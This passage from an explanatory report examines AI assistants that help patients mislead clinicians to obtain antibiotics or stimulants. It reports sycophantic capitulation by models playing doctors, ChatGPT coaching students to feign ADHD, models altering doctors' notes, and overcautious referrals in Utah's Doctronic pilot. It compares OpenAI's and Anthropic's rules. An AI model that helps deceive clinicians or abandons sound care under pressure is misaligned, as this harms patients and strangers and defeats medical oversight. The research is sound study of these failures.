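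The defence that users could get the same help elsewhere works fairly well for a list of symptoms that appears on any health website, but badly for a detailed story with answers to the doctor's likely follow-up questions, which is much harder to find. Also, if every AI company relied on this defence, each could point to the others, and all their assistants would write false medical histories.

The seriousness of the wrong matters too. Helping someone lie for a stimulant they plan to sell is worse than helping someone shade the truth about a missed appointment. If the patient's lie is fully justified, there is no wrong for the helper to be complicit in. More often, the lie does some harm and prevents a greater one. Lepora and Goodin would call helping in such cases a lesser evil, and they think admitting the evil is more honest than denying it. They were thinking partly of aid workers who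 have to supply a warlord to feed the hungry. A friend who coached a transgender patient in the 1970s could have been right to do so while regretting the effect on the next patient.

An assistant is in a weaker position than that friend because it usually hears one side of the story from a stranger and can't tell whether the clinic was unfair. It may also have a duty not to deceive third parties, which the developers' rules address. If an assistant can't be blamed for anything, the same questions apply to the company that decides how it responds.

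### What a lawyer may tell a witness

Lawyers have long had to distinguish between preparing witnesses to answer questions in court and helping them testify falsely. The American Bar Association's *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (2023), also known as Formal Opinion 508, explains how the profession makes this distinction. A lawyer who helps a witness testify falsely is breaking the profession's rules, but a lawyer who fails to prepare a witness may be breaking them too.

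Much of the permitted help carries over easily to a medical appointment.

| What a lawyer may do | A similar step for a patient |
|---|---|
| Use documents to refresh the witness's memory | Go through test results and a list of medicines |
| Identify likely questions | List what the doctor will probably ask |
| Suggest words that make the witness's meaning clear | Turn "it's awful" into when the pain comes and what it prevents |
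| Tell the witness not to guess | Suggest "I'm not sure" when a date is uncertain |

A lawyer can improperly coach a witness without directly telling them to lie. The American Bar Association considers it acceptable to explain that "I do not recall" can be a truthful answer, but it treats telling a witness "The less you recall the better" as the ethical equivalent of telling them to lie. The association's opinion opens with a scene from the television series *Deadwood*, in which a lawyer asks a client accused of murder whether the victim had ever killed one of the client's relatives, possibly a brother. The client, who had never mentioned a brother, takes the hint.

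The scene illustrates a risk of symptom checklists. An assistant that asks about one typical symptom after another may be taking a careful history, but it may also be teaching the user which symptoms to report. If it first asks the user to describe the problem in their own words, it can more easily tell which symptoms are theirs.

American courts haven't settled how far a lawyer may script testimony that is true. A federal court in Illinois found that preparing witnesses with written questions and answers was not prohibited coaching, while a court in California called it unacceptable to direct a witness to use or avoid particular words. A true script seems less troubling for a patient, since its purpose is to inform the doctor rather than to win a case. It can still cause problems if the patient repeats medical terms they don't understand.

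Lawyers can't defend themselves by saying they didn't know a client was lying if they deliberately avoided knowing. One court penalised a law firm for letting a client submit a false sworn statement. The client had insisted it was true, but the court held that no reasonable lawyer would have believed it, given the other evidence. An assistant usually has far less evidence than a law firm, but the same principle applies when a user says they feel fine and then asks for help sounding ill.

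Preparing a patient differs from preparing a witness in one important way. A lawyer may advise a witness to answer only the question asked, because the other side's lawyer can ask about anything missing. A doctor has only a short appointment and a patient who is supposed to be on the same side. Good preparation for a doctor therefore includes volunteering whatever might matter. Even for lawyers, advising a witness to omit material facts is unethical, according to Georgetown Law's *The Ethics of Witness Preparation*.

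### What the law forbids

In the United States, the legal risk depends heavily on the drug. Section 843 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code makes it a federal crime to knowingly obtain a controlled drug by misrepresentation, fraud, forgery, deception or subterfuge. The maximum sentence is four years in prison, or eight for someone with a prior conviction for certain drug crimes. Antibiotics and contraceptives aren't controlled drugs, so this provision doesn't apply to them.

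The same section could also cover a helper, because it prohibits knowingly using a means of communication to facilitate a drug felony. Each use is a separate offence. A person who texted a friend a false medical history, knowing that the friend would use it to get stimulants, might be committing a crime. It is less clear how this would apply to a chatbot or its developer, because the law requires knowledge or intent.

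Most states have their own laws against obtaining drugs by fraud, which *Health Law* (2013) traces to a model act on narcotics. According to CDC's *Law: Doctor Shopping*, almost every state adopted the wording of that 1932 act or a 1970 successor with few changes. These laws can also cover someone who conceals an important fact. A patient who truthfully describes their pain but hides that another doctor has prescribed them opioids could therefore break the law without saying anything false.

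Whether it is illegal to lie to get an ordinary antibiotic depends on the state. FindLaw reports that Kansas prohibits giving a provider false information "with the intent to deceive" to get prescription medication. That wording isn't limited to controlled drugs, so it may cover the traveller in Case A. In other states, lying about symptoms to get an antibiotic is often less clearly a crime, although a patient whose lie leads an insurer to pay could face a different kind of fraud claim.

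The main British fraud law does not distinguish between controlled drugs and other medicines, although Britain also has separate laws on controlled drugs. Under the *Fraud Act 2006*, whose fraud offence applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland but not Scotland, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false statement in order to gain money or property. Tablets are property, so the offence could in principle cover a lie told to get an antibiotic. The maximum sentence is ten years, though a prosecution over one exaggerated symptom seems very unlikely.

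The Act also covers false statements submitted to automated systems, so lying on an online clinic's questionnaire is no safer legally than lying to a doctor. Making or supplying an article for use in fraud is also an offence if the person knows or intends that use. An "article" can be electronic data, so a false script saved as a file might qualify.

Users may not realise any of this. The student in case B might think that adding a few false symptoms to an online form is like polishing a job application, but in the United States it could be a felony if it leads to a stimulant prescription. An assistant that wrote those symptoms for the student would expose them to the risk of prosecution as well as the risks of the drug.

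## What do the AI developers' own rules say?

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow their assistants to help people prepare honestly for a doctor, and neither wants them to help someone lie to get a controlled drug. The companies differ over lying to get ordinary medicines, such as antibiotics. OpenAI's rules depend mainly on whether the lie is illegal, which is often unclear, while Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to weigh the harm. They differ most over AI agents that fill in a clinic's form for the user. Anthropic wants Claude almost never to enter an answer it knows is false, but a user's explicit instruction can override OpenAI's rule against lying.

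### Two kinds of rulebook

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) explains how OpenAI's models should behave. It is a long list of instructions, many with sample conversations, and each instruction has a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule during a conversation. Businesses that build products on the models can override developer-level rules, and users can override user-level ones. Guidelines are weaker still, and hints from the context can override them.

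OpenAI has updated the Model Spec at least twice since the October 2025 version. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI added principles for teenage users in December 2025 and, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The notes mention no change to the rules on illicit behaviour, medical advice or lying, but both updates included small edits that OpenAI did not list.

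Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to build biological weapons, but none of these prohibitions concerns getting a medicine. For most other requests, it explains Anthropic's reasons and leaves Claude to apply them.

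Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, and the models may not always behave that way. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests to measure how closely they follow it.

### OpenAI's ban on illicit help

The most relevant rule in the Model Spec is a root-level ban on facilitating illicit behaviour, including by giving instructions, practical steps or improvements to a plan the user already has. Once a user reveals an illicit purpose, the assistant must withhold even information it would give anyone else, because helping would imply approval. In OpenAI's example, the assistant should calculate the volume of a "spherical bomb" for someone who simply asks, but not for someone who says they need to know how much explosive to buy.

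If the user's purpose is unclear, the assistant should assume good intentions. It must never question users about their purpose in order to decide whether to refuse, because questioning would burden honest users and dishonest ones could simply lie. But this also means that a user who admits to a bad purpose gets less help than one who hides it. A student who says they want to fake ADHD will be refused, but can open a new chat and ask what the symptoms are.

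OpenAI accepts this weakness. In another of its examples, the assistant tells a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods but won't help a would-be thief, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. OpenAI treats that deception as misuse by the user, and can respond by taking action against the user's account.

The assistant can still ask questions to give better help. It could ask the student in case B what difficulties they have noticed and when these began, since truthful preparation has to start there. If the student says there are none and asks the assistant to supply some, the assistant has learned of an illicit purpose without looking for it.

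The Model Spec's closest example to a false medical history is a user who asks how to copy a doctor's signature so that an insurance claim will go through faster. The assistant should decline, but offer to explain how to appeal, find a patient advocate or contact the hospital's billing department. OpenAI marks a bare refusal as a violation, because the user's goal is legitimate even though the method is not. Many patients who consider lying to a doctor also have a legitimate goal.

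The ban clearly applies if the student in case B asks for invented symptoms, because lying to get a stimulant is a federal crime in the United States. The assistant should refuse and offer to help the student describe any real difficulties. It should also refuse if the student pastes in a false history and asks for better grammar. OpenAI generally lets the assistant edit or translate sensitive text that a user supplies, but this exception doesn't override the ban on improving an illicit plan.

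If the student is under 18, OpenAI's principles for teenagers also apply. Under these, OpenAI tells its models not to take part in substance misuse by teenagers or in efforts to conceal harm, and to encourage teenagers to involve a parent or another trusted adult.

### Information without a diagnosis

Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should give medical information but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. It should also add a short disclaimer or suggest seeing a professional when appropriate. In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. A good answer explains that a drop in blood pressure is the typical cause and lists signs that call for a doctor, while a bad one simply tells the user that they have the condition. This is a developer-level rule, so a company building a medical product can change it.

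This allows the assistant to tell the traveller in Case A how little antibiotics do for most sinus infections and which symptoms need urgent care, but it should not say that this particular traveller doesn't need an antibiotic. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy also applies, because the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. The traveller has assumed that an antibiotic is the right treatment, and an assistant that only supplied the wording would leave that mistake uncorrected.

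OpenAI also has usage policies, which apply to its customers rather than its models. The version effective October 29, 2025 prohibits using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Someone preparing for an appointment will soon see one, so the policy seems to leave plenty of room for truthful preparation. But the professional can't provide much of a safeguard if the patient gives them a false history.

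### A lie that may not be illegal

OpenAI's rules are harder to apply if the traveller asks the assistant to make the symptoms sound worse than they are. The Model Spec doesn't define "illicit", which can mean illegal or just improper. OpenAI's explanation of its root-level rules suggests the narrower meaning, since it refers to behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes, cause direct physical harm, break laws or undermine the order of authority. Lying to get an antibiotic could be an offence in Kansas or England, but its status is less clear in many other places, and the assistant may not know where the user lives.

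If the lie isn't illicit, no other rule clearly forbids the assistant from writing it. Applying the root-level rule on hazardous information to a request for sinus infection antibiotics would be a stretch. That rule covers detailed steps for activities that could harm people, and an unneeded antibiotic does slightly harm others, but OpenAI's examples are explosives, dangerous viruses and illegal drug manufacture. The rule against lying protects third parties such as doctors, but it applies at the user level, so an explicit request can override it.

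OpenAI also tells the assistant not to refuse anything unless a rule requires it. Read literally, this means the assistant should write the traveller's false history. One guideline lets it first point out briefly that a request may conflict with the user's long-term goals, but once the user understands the concern, the assistant should respect their decision.

OpenAI probably doesn't intend this result. It tells models to follow the spirit of their instructions and to consider the interests of third parties. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats the Model Spec's opening goals as a guide to unclear cases, and one of those goals is to prevent serious harm to others. Antibiotics are still a difficult case, because a single course rarely does serious harm, though millions of courses together do. OpenAI also says it does not train its models to decide which instructions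 to obey based on their own view of what is good for society.

The usage policies cover part of the gap. OpenAI warns that using a model's output to mislead others may violate its policies, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (December 2024) more explicitly prohibits "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions", whether or not they are illegal. But rules like these mainly put the responsibility on the user and don't specify what an assistant should write when the traveller asks.

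Relying on legality also groups together cases that differ in the harm they do. In much of the United States, lying to get a contraceptive falls into the same legal grey area as lying to get an antibiotic, although only the second puts strangers at risk. OpenAI could fix much of this by adding an example about a false medical history next to the one about the forged signature.

### How Anthropic weighs the harm

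Anthropic sets Claude a stricter standard of honesty than most people set themselves. Claude should not tell even white lies or mislead anyone with technically true statements. But Askell and colleagues apply this standard to Claude's own sincere assertions, meaning claims it presents as true. A persuasive essay a user requests is not a lie, even if Claude disagrees with its conclusion. A false medical history for a patient to recite isn't Claude's own claim either, so whether Claude should write it depends on the harm it could do.

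The constitution's account of good professional conduct includes not deceiving third parties on behalf of the people whose instructions Claude follows. Writing a false medical history might count as that kind of deception, although the patient is the one who tells the lie. This gives Claude another reason to decline, but Anthropic does not explain how the standard applies when Claude only writes the words.

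The constitution lists several factors for judging harm. Applied to a request for invented symptoms, they look like this:

| Factor | Traveller in Case A | Student in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Side effects in about one in eight people, and a small chance of harming someone else | Depends on the student's health and on whether they share the pills |
| Severity | Usually mild for the traveller, but occasionally fatal for someone who catches a resistant infection | Can include dependence, heart problems or a missed diagnosis |
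| Breadth | A tiny risk spread over many people | The student and anyone who gets the pills |
| Consent | The traveller accepts the risk, but the doctor and strangers do not | The student accepts the risk, but the assessor does not |
| Counterfactual effect (what Claude adds to help available elsewhere) | Little for a list of symptoms, more for a tailored story | The same, but a story counts for more because the assessment depends on it |

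Askell and colleagues give no weights for these factors, so two careful readers could disagree about the traveller. The traveller would lose almost nothing if the assistant refused to invent symptoms, because the antibiotic offers very little benefit and the traveller can still tell the doctor about the real pain and the trip. This weakens the argument that a cost to other people of around $10 is too small to justify a refusal.

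The student's case is easier because the possible harm is more serious and the lie is illegal in the United States. The constitution makes a similar point about stated intent. Claude should normally help a user who asks how to reset a bank password, but not if the user says the account belongs to their grandmother and they plan to steal her money.

Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to take risks with their own health. If an activity is legal and endangers only the user, Claude should weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy, and usually lean toward autonomy. Neither invented medical history meets both conditions, since the traveller's antibiotic affects other people and the student's lie is a crime. The woman in Case C comes much closer to meeting them. If she asks what could happen if she keeps taking her pill without a check-up, Claude should tell her frankly,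 even if it thinks she would be wiser to get her blood pressure measured.

### A thousand senders and two newspapers

Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, Askell and colleagues suggest that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best across that group. Claude should refuse a sufficiently dangerous request even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, but it should help with a sufficiently harmless one even if most senders intend harm.

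Suppose 1,000 people with ordinary sinus infections ask Claude what to tell a doctor to get an antibiotic, and its answer gets all of them a prescription. More of them would have side effects than would recover faster because of the drug, even if they were all honest. The best answer for the group therefore has to include the evidence on whether antibiotics help, as well as advice on describing the illness.

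Suppose 1,000 students ask what happens in an ADHD assessment. Nobody knows how many of them plan to lie. A general explanation helps the honest students prepare and gives the others little they couldn't find on a health website. A made-up history of symptoms would be useless to a student with real difficulties, who needs help describing their own, so Claude can refuse to write one without knowing how many students are honest.

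Another exercise is to imagine two hostile newspaper stories, one about harm done by AI assistants and the other about preachy, paternalistic ones. A good answer should give neither reporter material. For the traveller, the first story might describe a chatbot that coached patients to get antibiotics they didn't need, and the second might describe one that lectured a person in pain about superbugs. An assistant can avoid both by briefly explaining that the drug is unlikely to help and then helping the traveller describe the pain accurately.

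The newspaper test works less well for harms that rarely make news. Reporters would probably write about a student who died after taking stimulants that a chatbot had helped them get, but nobody could trace a death from a resistant infection to one traveller's antibiotic prescription. The exercise with 1,000 senders is a better guide to antibiotics because it adds up small harms that no reporter would notice.

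### When an agent fills in the form

An AI agent can act for the user as well as write text. OpenAI (2026) lets developers build agents that complete tasks in a web browser, and one of those tasks could be filling in a clinic's questionnaire. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can also buy things. Users review each purchase and authorise the payment first, according to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes.

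When an assistant only drafts an answer, the user decides whether to give it to the clinic. An agent that answers "no" to a question about high blood pressure and submits the form is itself making the statement to the clinic. If it knows the answer is false, it is lying to a third party that will rely on the answer to decide whether the medicine is safe.

An agent filling in the form can fairly be described as only a typist when it passes on what the user told it and has no reason to doubt it. The answers are then still the patient's, and if one turns out to be wrong, the user lied or made a mistake. But if the user mentioned a heart condition earlier in the conversation, an agent that denies it on the form is knowingly taking part in the deception, as a human typist would be.

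Under Anthropic's rules, it matters a lot whether Claude drafts a text for the user or fills in the form itself. Askell and colleagues want Claude basically never to lie to anyone it interacts with, including people whose instructions it doesn't follow, and a user can't switch this off. When Claude drafts a text for the user, it can weigh the likely harm against the benefit. When it fills in the form, it should refuse to enter the false answer, even if the harm seems small, and tell the user that it has left the question blank.

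OpenAI's rules are nearly as strict when the user hasn't asked for a lie. An agent may not deceive anyone unless its instructions explicitly authorise it, and a general request to renew a prescription doesn't count as authorisation. This matters because an agent could guess at a missing answer on the form just to finish the task. If the woman in Case C hasn't given a recent blood pressure reading, the agent has to stop and ask for one. A made-up reading could get her a pill that is unsafe for her, even though she never asked anyone to lie.

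The two companies' rules differ if she says that her blood pressure is high and tells the agent to enter a normal reading. OpenAI's rule against lying no longer prevents this, because she has explicitly overridden it. The agent would need other grounds to refuse, such as the physical danger to her or the ban on illicit behaviour. In England, the Fraud Act covers false statements made to automated systems, so the ban might well apply there, but this is less certain in many American states. OpenAI could remove this uncertainty by not letting users override the rule against lying when someone else will rely on the answer to make a safety decision.

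Before a dot pays, the user sees the seller, the items, the total and the card. OpenAI does not list the answers on a medical form among the things to review, so the user's approval of a purchase doesn't solve the problem. An agent should show the user every medical answer before it submits the form, and leave the user to tick any box confirming that the answers are true. This would let the user catch honest mistakes as well as guesses.

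Neither company wants the agent to report a dishonest user to the clinic. OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of laws or morality, and Anthropic wants Claude, at least for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. The agent can refuse to submit the false answer, explain why and hand the form back, but the user can still complete and submit it themselves.

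## How do AI systems behave now, as the patient's helper and as the prescriber?

Chatbots can help a patient deceive a clinician, and AI models acting as doctors often agree to treatment that a patient doesn't need. In one experiment, students who used advice from ChatGPT to fake ADHD were harder to detect than students who only knew the symptoms. In another, 19 models playing emergency doctors agreed to 38% of requests for unnecessary antibiotics, although the two best models refused every time. Newer models still often abandon good advice when a user keeps asking for something worse. An AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah has a better record, but its task is much easier, and doctors were still approving every renewal seven months after it started.

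### Coaching for an ADHD assessment

Some people without ADHD can fake it in an assessment. Fuermaier and Niesten (2025), in *ChatGPT Helps Students Feign ADHD*, tested whether a chatbot makes this easier. They collected questions from 22 students, used them to query ChatGPT at length, and condensed its answers into a short information sheet. They randomly assigned 110 university students to three groups. A control group of 42 did not pretend to have ADHD. The other two groups did, one of 35 students who first received information about the symptoms and one of 33 who first received the ChatGPT sheet.

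All the students took a clinical assessment that measured ADHD symptoms, difficulties in daily life, selective attention and working memory. Those with the ChatGPT sheet exaggerated less than those who had only learned the symptoms, and did less badly on the cognitive tests, so the assessment detected fewer of them. The differences were small to medium, which by the usual convention means about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance, so they could not pick the most striking comparison afterwards.

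An older experiment helps show what the chatbot added. *The effects of symptom information coaching on the feigning of adult ADHD* (2017) compared people who had ADHD, students who answered honestly, and two groups of undergraduates without ADHD who tried to fake it. Only one of the faking groups received information about the symptoms, and this made no significant difference to how well they faked.

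Together, the experiments suggest that a list of symptoms does little to help someone deceive an assessor, while tailored advice on the assessment is more useful. This supports treating the two differently, as the developers' rules allow. But the comparison is indirect, because the 2025 study had no group that faked ADHD without coaching. Neither study compared a chatbot with a search engine or a human expert, so good advice from another source might have worked just as well.

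The size of the risk outside the laboratory is also uncertain. The students in the experiment weren't trying to get pills, and the researchers questioned ChatGPT for them. A student who asks only one or two questions might learn less. But current models are more capable than the version of ChatGPT used in a study published in March 2025, and unlike a printed sheet, they can answer follow-up questions.

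The student in case B might not need coaching to get a false diagnosis. The 2017 study notes that faked ADHD is especially hard to recognise when an evaluation uses only self-report questionnaires. It found that performance validity tests, which help show whether someone is deliberately doing badly, were moderately effective. An online clinic that leaves out these tests is easier to deceive, whether or not the patient uses AI.

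Chatbots can also help people falsify documents. *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (Yadav and Yadav, 2026) found that several families of commercial models seldom refused to alter a doctor's note.

None of these studies measured how assistants respond when a user asks what to tell a doctor to get a medicine. The ADHD experiment used answers that ChatGPT had already given, so it can't show how often ChatGPT refuses such requests, or how often a chatbot refuses to help a student who only wants to explain real difficulties.

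### When a user disputes a correct answer

A chatbot can also harm a patient by agreeing with a mistake. If it abandons a correct answer because the user objects, the user may go to the appointment convinced of something false. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) measured this form of sycophancy with 500 medical questions and five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each question was paired with a plausible false claim, which a physician checked. The user made the claim in the first message in some trials, and in others disputed the model's answer after it had answered correctly.

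The models accepted the false claim in 2.5% of trials when it came in the first message and in 7.0% when the user disputed a correct answer. An earlier test, SycEval, found sycophancy more common with claims in the first message, so the effect of timing may depend on the models and the method. Acceptance after a dispute ranged from 0.4% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B also judged all the answers, which could have biased the results in its favour, but its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human raters.

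The odds that a model gave way to a challenge were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. Citing invented research made a false claim more persuasive in a first message but less persuasive as a challenge to a model that had already answered, apparently because the model then examined the evidence more closely. Including the verified answer in a model's instructions reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it.

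The rates also varied more between questions than between models, so an average of 7% is a poor guide to any particular illness. These disputes were also about facts, whereas a patient may accept that an antibiotic probably won't help and still want it. Models have done much worse in tests of that kind of pressure.

### Nineteen models as emergency doctors

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would give patients care they didn't need. Each model played an emergency doctor in three cases. One patient had hurt their back three days earlier and wanted an opioid. Another, much like the traveller in Case A, had eight days of facial pain and congestion without signs of a bacterial infection, and wanted an antibiotic. The third had typical migraine symptoms and wanted a CT scan, a detailed X-ray of the head. Clinical guidelines advise against all three in these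 circumstances.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patient and had instructions never to accept a refusal. In each visit, it used one of five approaches, such as expressing fear, citing supposed research or simply persisting. The model playing the doctor had the relevant guideline in its instructions and was supposed to follow it while being helpful and empathetic. After ten exchanges, a panel of three models decided by majority vote whether the doctor had agreed to the request. Each model playing the doctor went through every combination of case and approach five times, for 75 visits per model and 1,425 in total.

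The models agreed to 44.0% of requests for CT scans, 37.9% of requests for antibiotics and 27.2% of requests for opioids. These rates varied widely between models.

| Model | CT scan | Antibiotic | Opioid | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 100% | 64% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 60% | 12% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 52% | 32% | 56% | 47% |
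| GPT-5 | 52% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Newer models were not consistently better. The old GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed to 64% of requests, fewer than Llama 4 Maverick, while the small GPT-4.1 Nano agreed to only 9%. An overall score can also mislead, since GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but ordered about half of the unneeded scans.

All five of the patient's approaches had nearly the same success rate, between 35% and 39%. Human doctors in the American antidepressant trial, by contrast, responded somewhat differently to a request that named a brand than to a general one. The models' results depended on which model played the doctor and, to a lesser extent, on what the patient wanted.

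Peng and colleagues suggest that the models gave more weight to vivid, immediate harms, such as an opioid overdose, than to slow or widely spread ones. If so, the models would be poor at protecting the public from antimicrobial resistance. But the experiment can't confirm this explanation. Developers may have trained their models to be especially careful with opioids. GPT-5 Mini also went against the pattern, prescribing opioids more readily than antibiotics.

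The panel's verdicts are fairly reliable. Two physicians independently rated 95 of the conversations and agreed almost perfectly with the panel on whether the model had given in. They were more critical of some refusals, judging that the model had avoided the question in 5% and 11% of the conversations, while the panel found no such cases. A patient who gets an evasive answer is protected from the wrong drug but still doesn't know what to do.

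The experiment's design has more serious limits. Few real patients argue through ten exchanges, and with only 25 visits for each model and case, the individual figures are imprecise. No human doctors took part, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better. All three requests were unjustified, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score for resisting pressure. Such a model might wrongly refuse an antibiotic to the woman in case D, who probably does need one.

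The simulated patients also pressed for treatment but did not invent symptoms. A model that follows guidelines strictly can resist that pressure and still be easy to deceive, because applying the guidelines depends on what the patient reports. If a patient gave a false history that met the criteria, even Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have had a reason to prescribe.

### Newer models and persistent users

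Peng and colleagues ran their test in October 2025, and several developers have released new models since then. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested some of the newer models on 450 cases they built from clinical guidelines and reference works. In each case, someone asked for advice about an older parent, a child or an animal, and the model answered as a physician or vet.

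In the neutral version of each case, the user asked an open question and followed up on the answer. In another version, the user wanted a specific option that was worse for the patient. The conversations lasted up to five turns, and an AI judge looked for the first piece of inappropriate advice. The last two columns of this table include only cases that the model had answered appropriately in the neutral version.

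| Model | Appropriate first answer | Inappropriate advice by turn five, neutral user | Inappropriate advice by turn five, user wanted the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 4% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 4% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 16% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 19% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74% | 41% | 75% |

Most of the failures came after the first answer, so a test that scores only that answer would have missed them. When the user wanted the worse option, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of cases at first, 42% after one follow-up and 70% by the fifth turn.

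The AI judge probably overestimated the problem. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations about children and older adults. In the matched cases among them, a stated preference raised the failure rate by 20 percentage points by one trainee's ratings and 17 by the other's, compared with 47 by the AI judge's. Both trainees found that the preference made the advice worse, but their ratings suggest that the true failure rates are well below those in the table.

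Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request in SycoEval-EM, but its successor's result here doesn't show that Claude has become more sycophantic, because the two studies tested models differently. Peng and colleagues gave each model the relevant guideline, while Mishra and colleagues did not. Mishra and colleagues also counted any inappropriate plan as a failure, including one that left out necessary care. The difference in results suggests that companies that deploy AI prescribers should put the guideline in their instructions, although many of the 19 models in SycoEval-EM gave in even with the guideline.

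A model can state the medical facts correctly and still give the user what they ask for. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 kept objecting to an acid-reducing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, but offered it anyway. An assistant could fail the traveller in Case A in the same way, by explaining that antibiotics rarely help with sinus infections and then helping the traveller get them. Practical objections from users were especially effective. When the user also stressed doubts about whether the recommended care was manageable, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 34% to 65%. The traveller's flight the next morning is a practical objection of this kind.

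In 112 of the eldercare cases, Mishra and colleagues also compared users asking for themselves with users asking for a parent. A preference for the worse option raised the failure rate by 35 percentage points when the patient expressed it and 33 points when an adult child did. The models were about equally willing to accommodate users whether or not those users would suffer the consequences. The study did not test harm to strangers, but it gives no reason to expect models to resist a request for antibiotics more firmly because some of the harm falls on other people.

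In the cases about children, the models failed somewhat less often when the researchers told them to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes. Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate fell from 57% to 42%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40% to 32%.

These conversations were simulations with unusually persistent users, so they don't measure how often such failures happen in practice. The models tested are also no longer the newest, since Mishra and colleagues used one from OpenAI's next generation, GPT-6 Luna, as their judge.

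### How Utah's AI renews prescriptions

An AI system from the company Doctronic has been handling real prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. A state office can temporarily relax state rules that would otherwise stop companies from trying AI products. Its contract with Doctronic lasts 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows the contract's safety and privacy terms.

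Doctronic's AI system in Utah can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, but no injections. It can't prescribe controlled drugs, start a new medicine or change a treatment plan, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

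Patients confirm their identity on a website. The chatbot then asks about their medicines and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy; otherwise, it transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, reports a charge of $4 per renewal.

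Of the four cases, only the woman in Case C could plausibly use this service. The traveller wants a new medicine and the student wants a controlled drug. The database makes it hard to invent a prescription, but a patient can still hide high blood pressure or another condition.

Human review becomes lighter over three phases. At first, a physician has to approve every renewal, which Dinsmore says applies to the first 250 in each class of drug. Physicians then check about 10% of the AI's decisions, and the last phase relies on random sampling. The Associated Press reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to automatic renewals soon, but Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first phase about seven months after it began.

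### What the first five months showed

Doctors mostly agreed with the AI in Utah's prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal for about 72% of requests and passed the others to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctors accepted 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases. Overall, at least one doctor agreed with the AI on 97% of the recommended renewals.

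The pilot also gives some idea of how often an AI prescriber is too cautious. Doctors thought that 31% of the requests passed to them hadn't needed their attention, which is about 9 of every 100 requests overall. Passing on a request unnecessarily is less harmful than refusing it, because the patient can still get the medicine from a doctor. The state's AI office said that excess caution was welcome in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. That would save patients time, but the company also has a financial reason to do it, because it charges for renewals.

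These results are encouraging but weak evidence of safety. The sample was small, and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. They also judged each case from the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. Agreement between a doctor and an AI also doesn't show what happened to the patient afterwards.

The state's AI office reported no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, but said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The office concluded that the safeguards would stop the system from supplying controlled drugs and made harm unlikely for typical users. Its conclusion about typical users does not cover patients who arrive with a false story.

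It is hard to decide how much agreement is enough. In a separate Utah pilot, the company Legion is testing AI renewals of psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short. However, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, says Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. If doctors disagree with one another on nearly one renewal in ten, an AI can reach 98% only on easier cases or with more lenient reviewers.

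### What doctors object to

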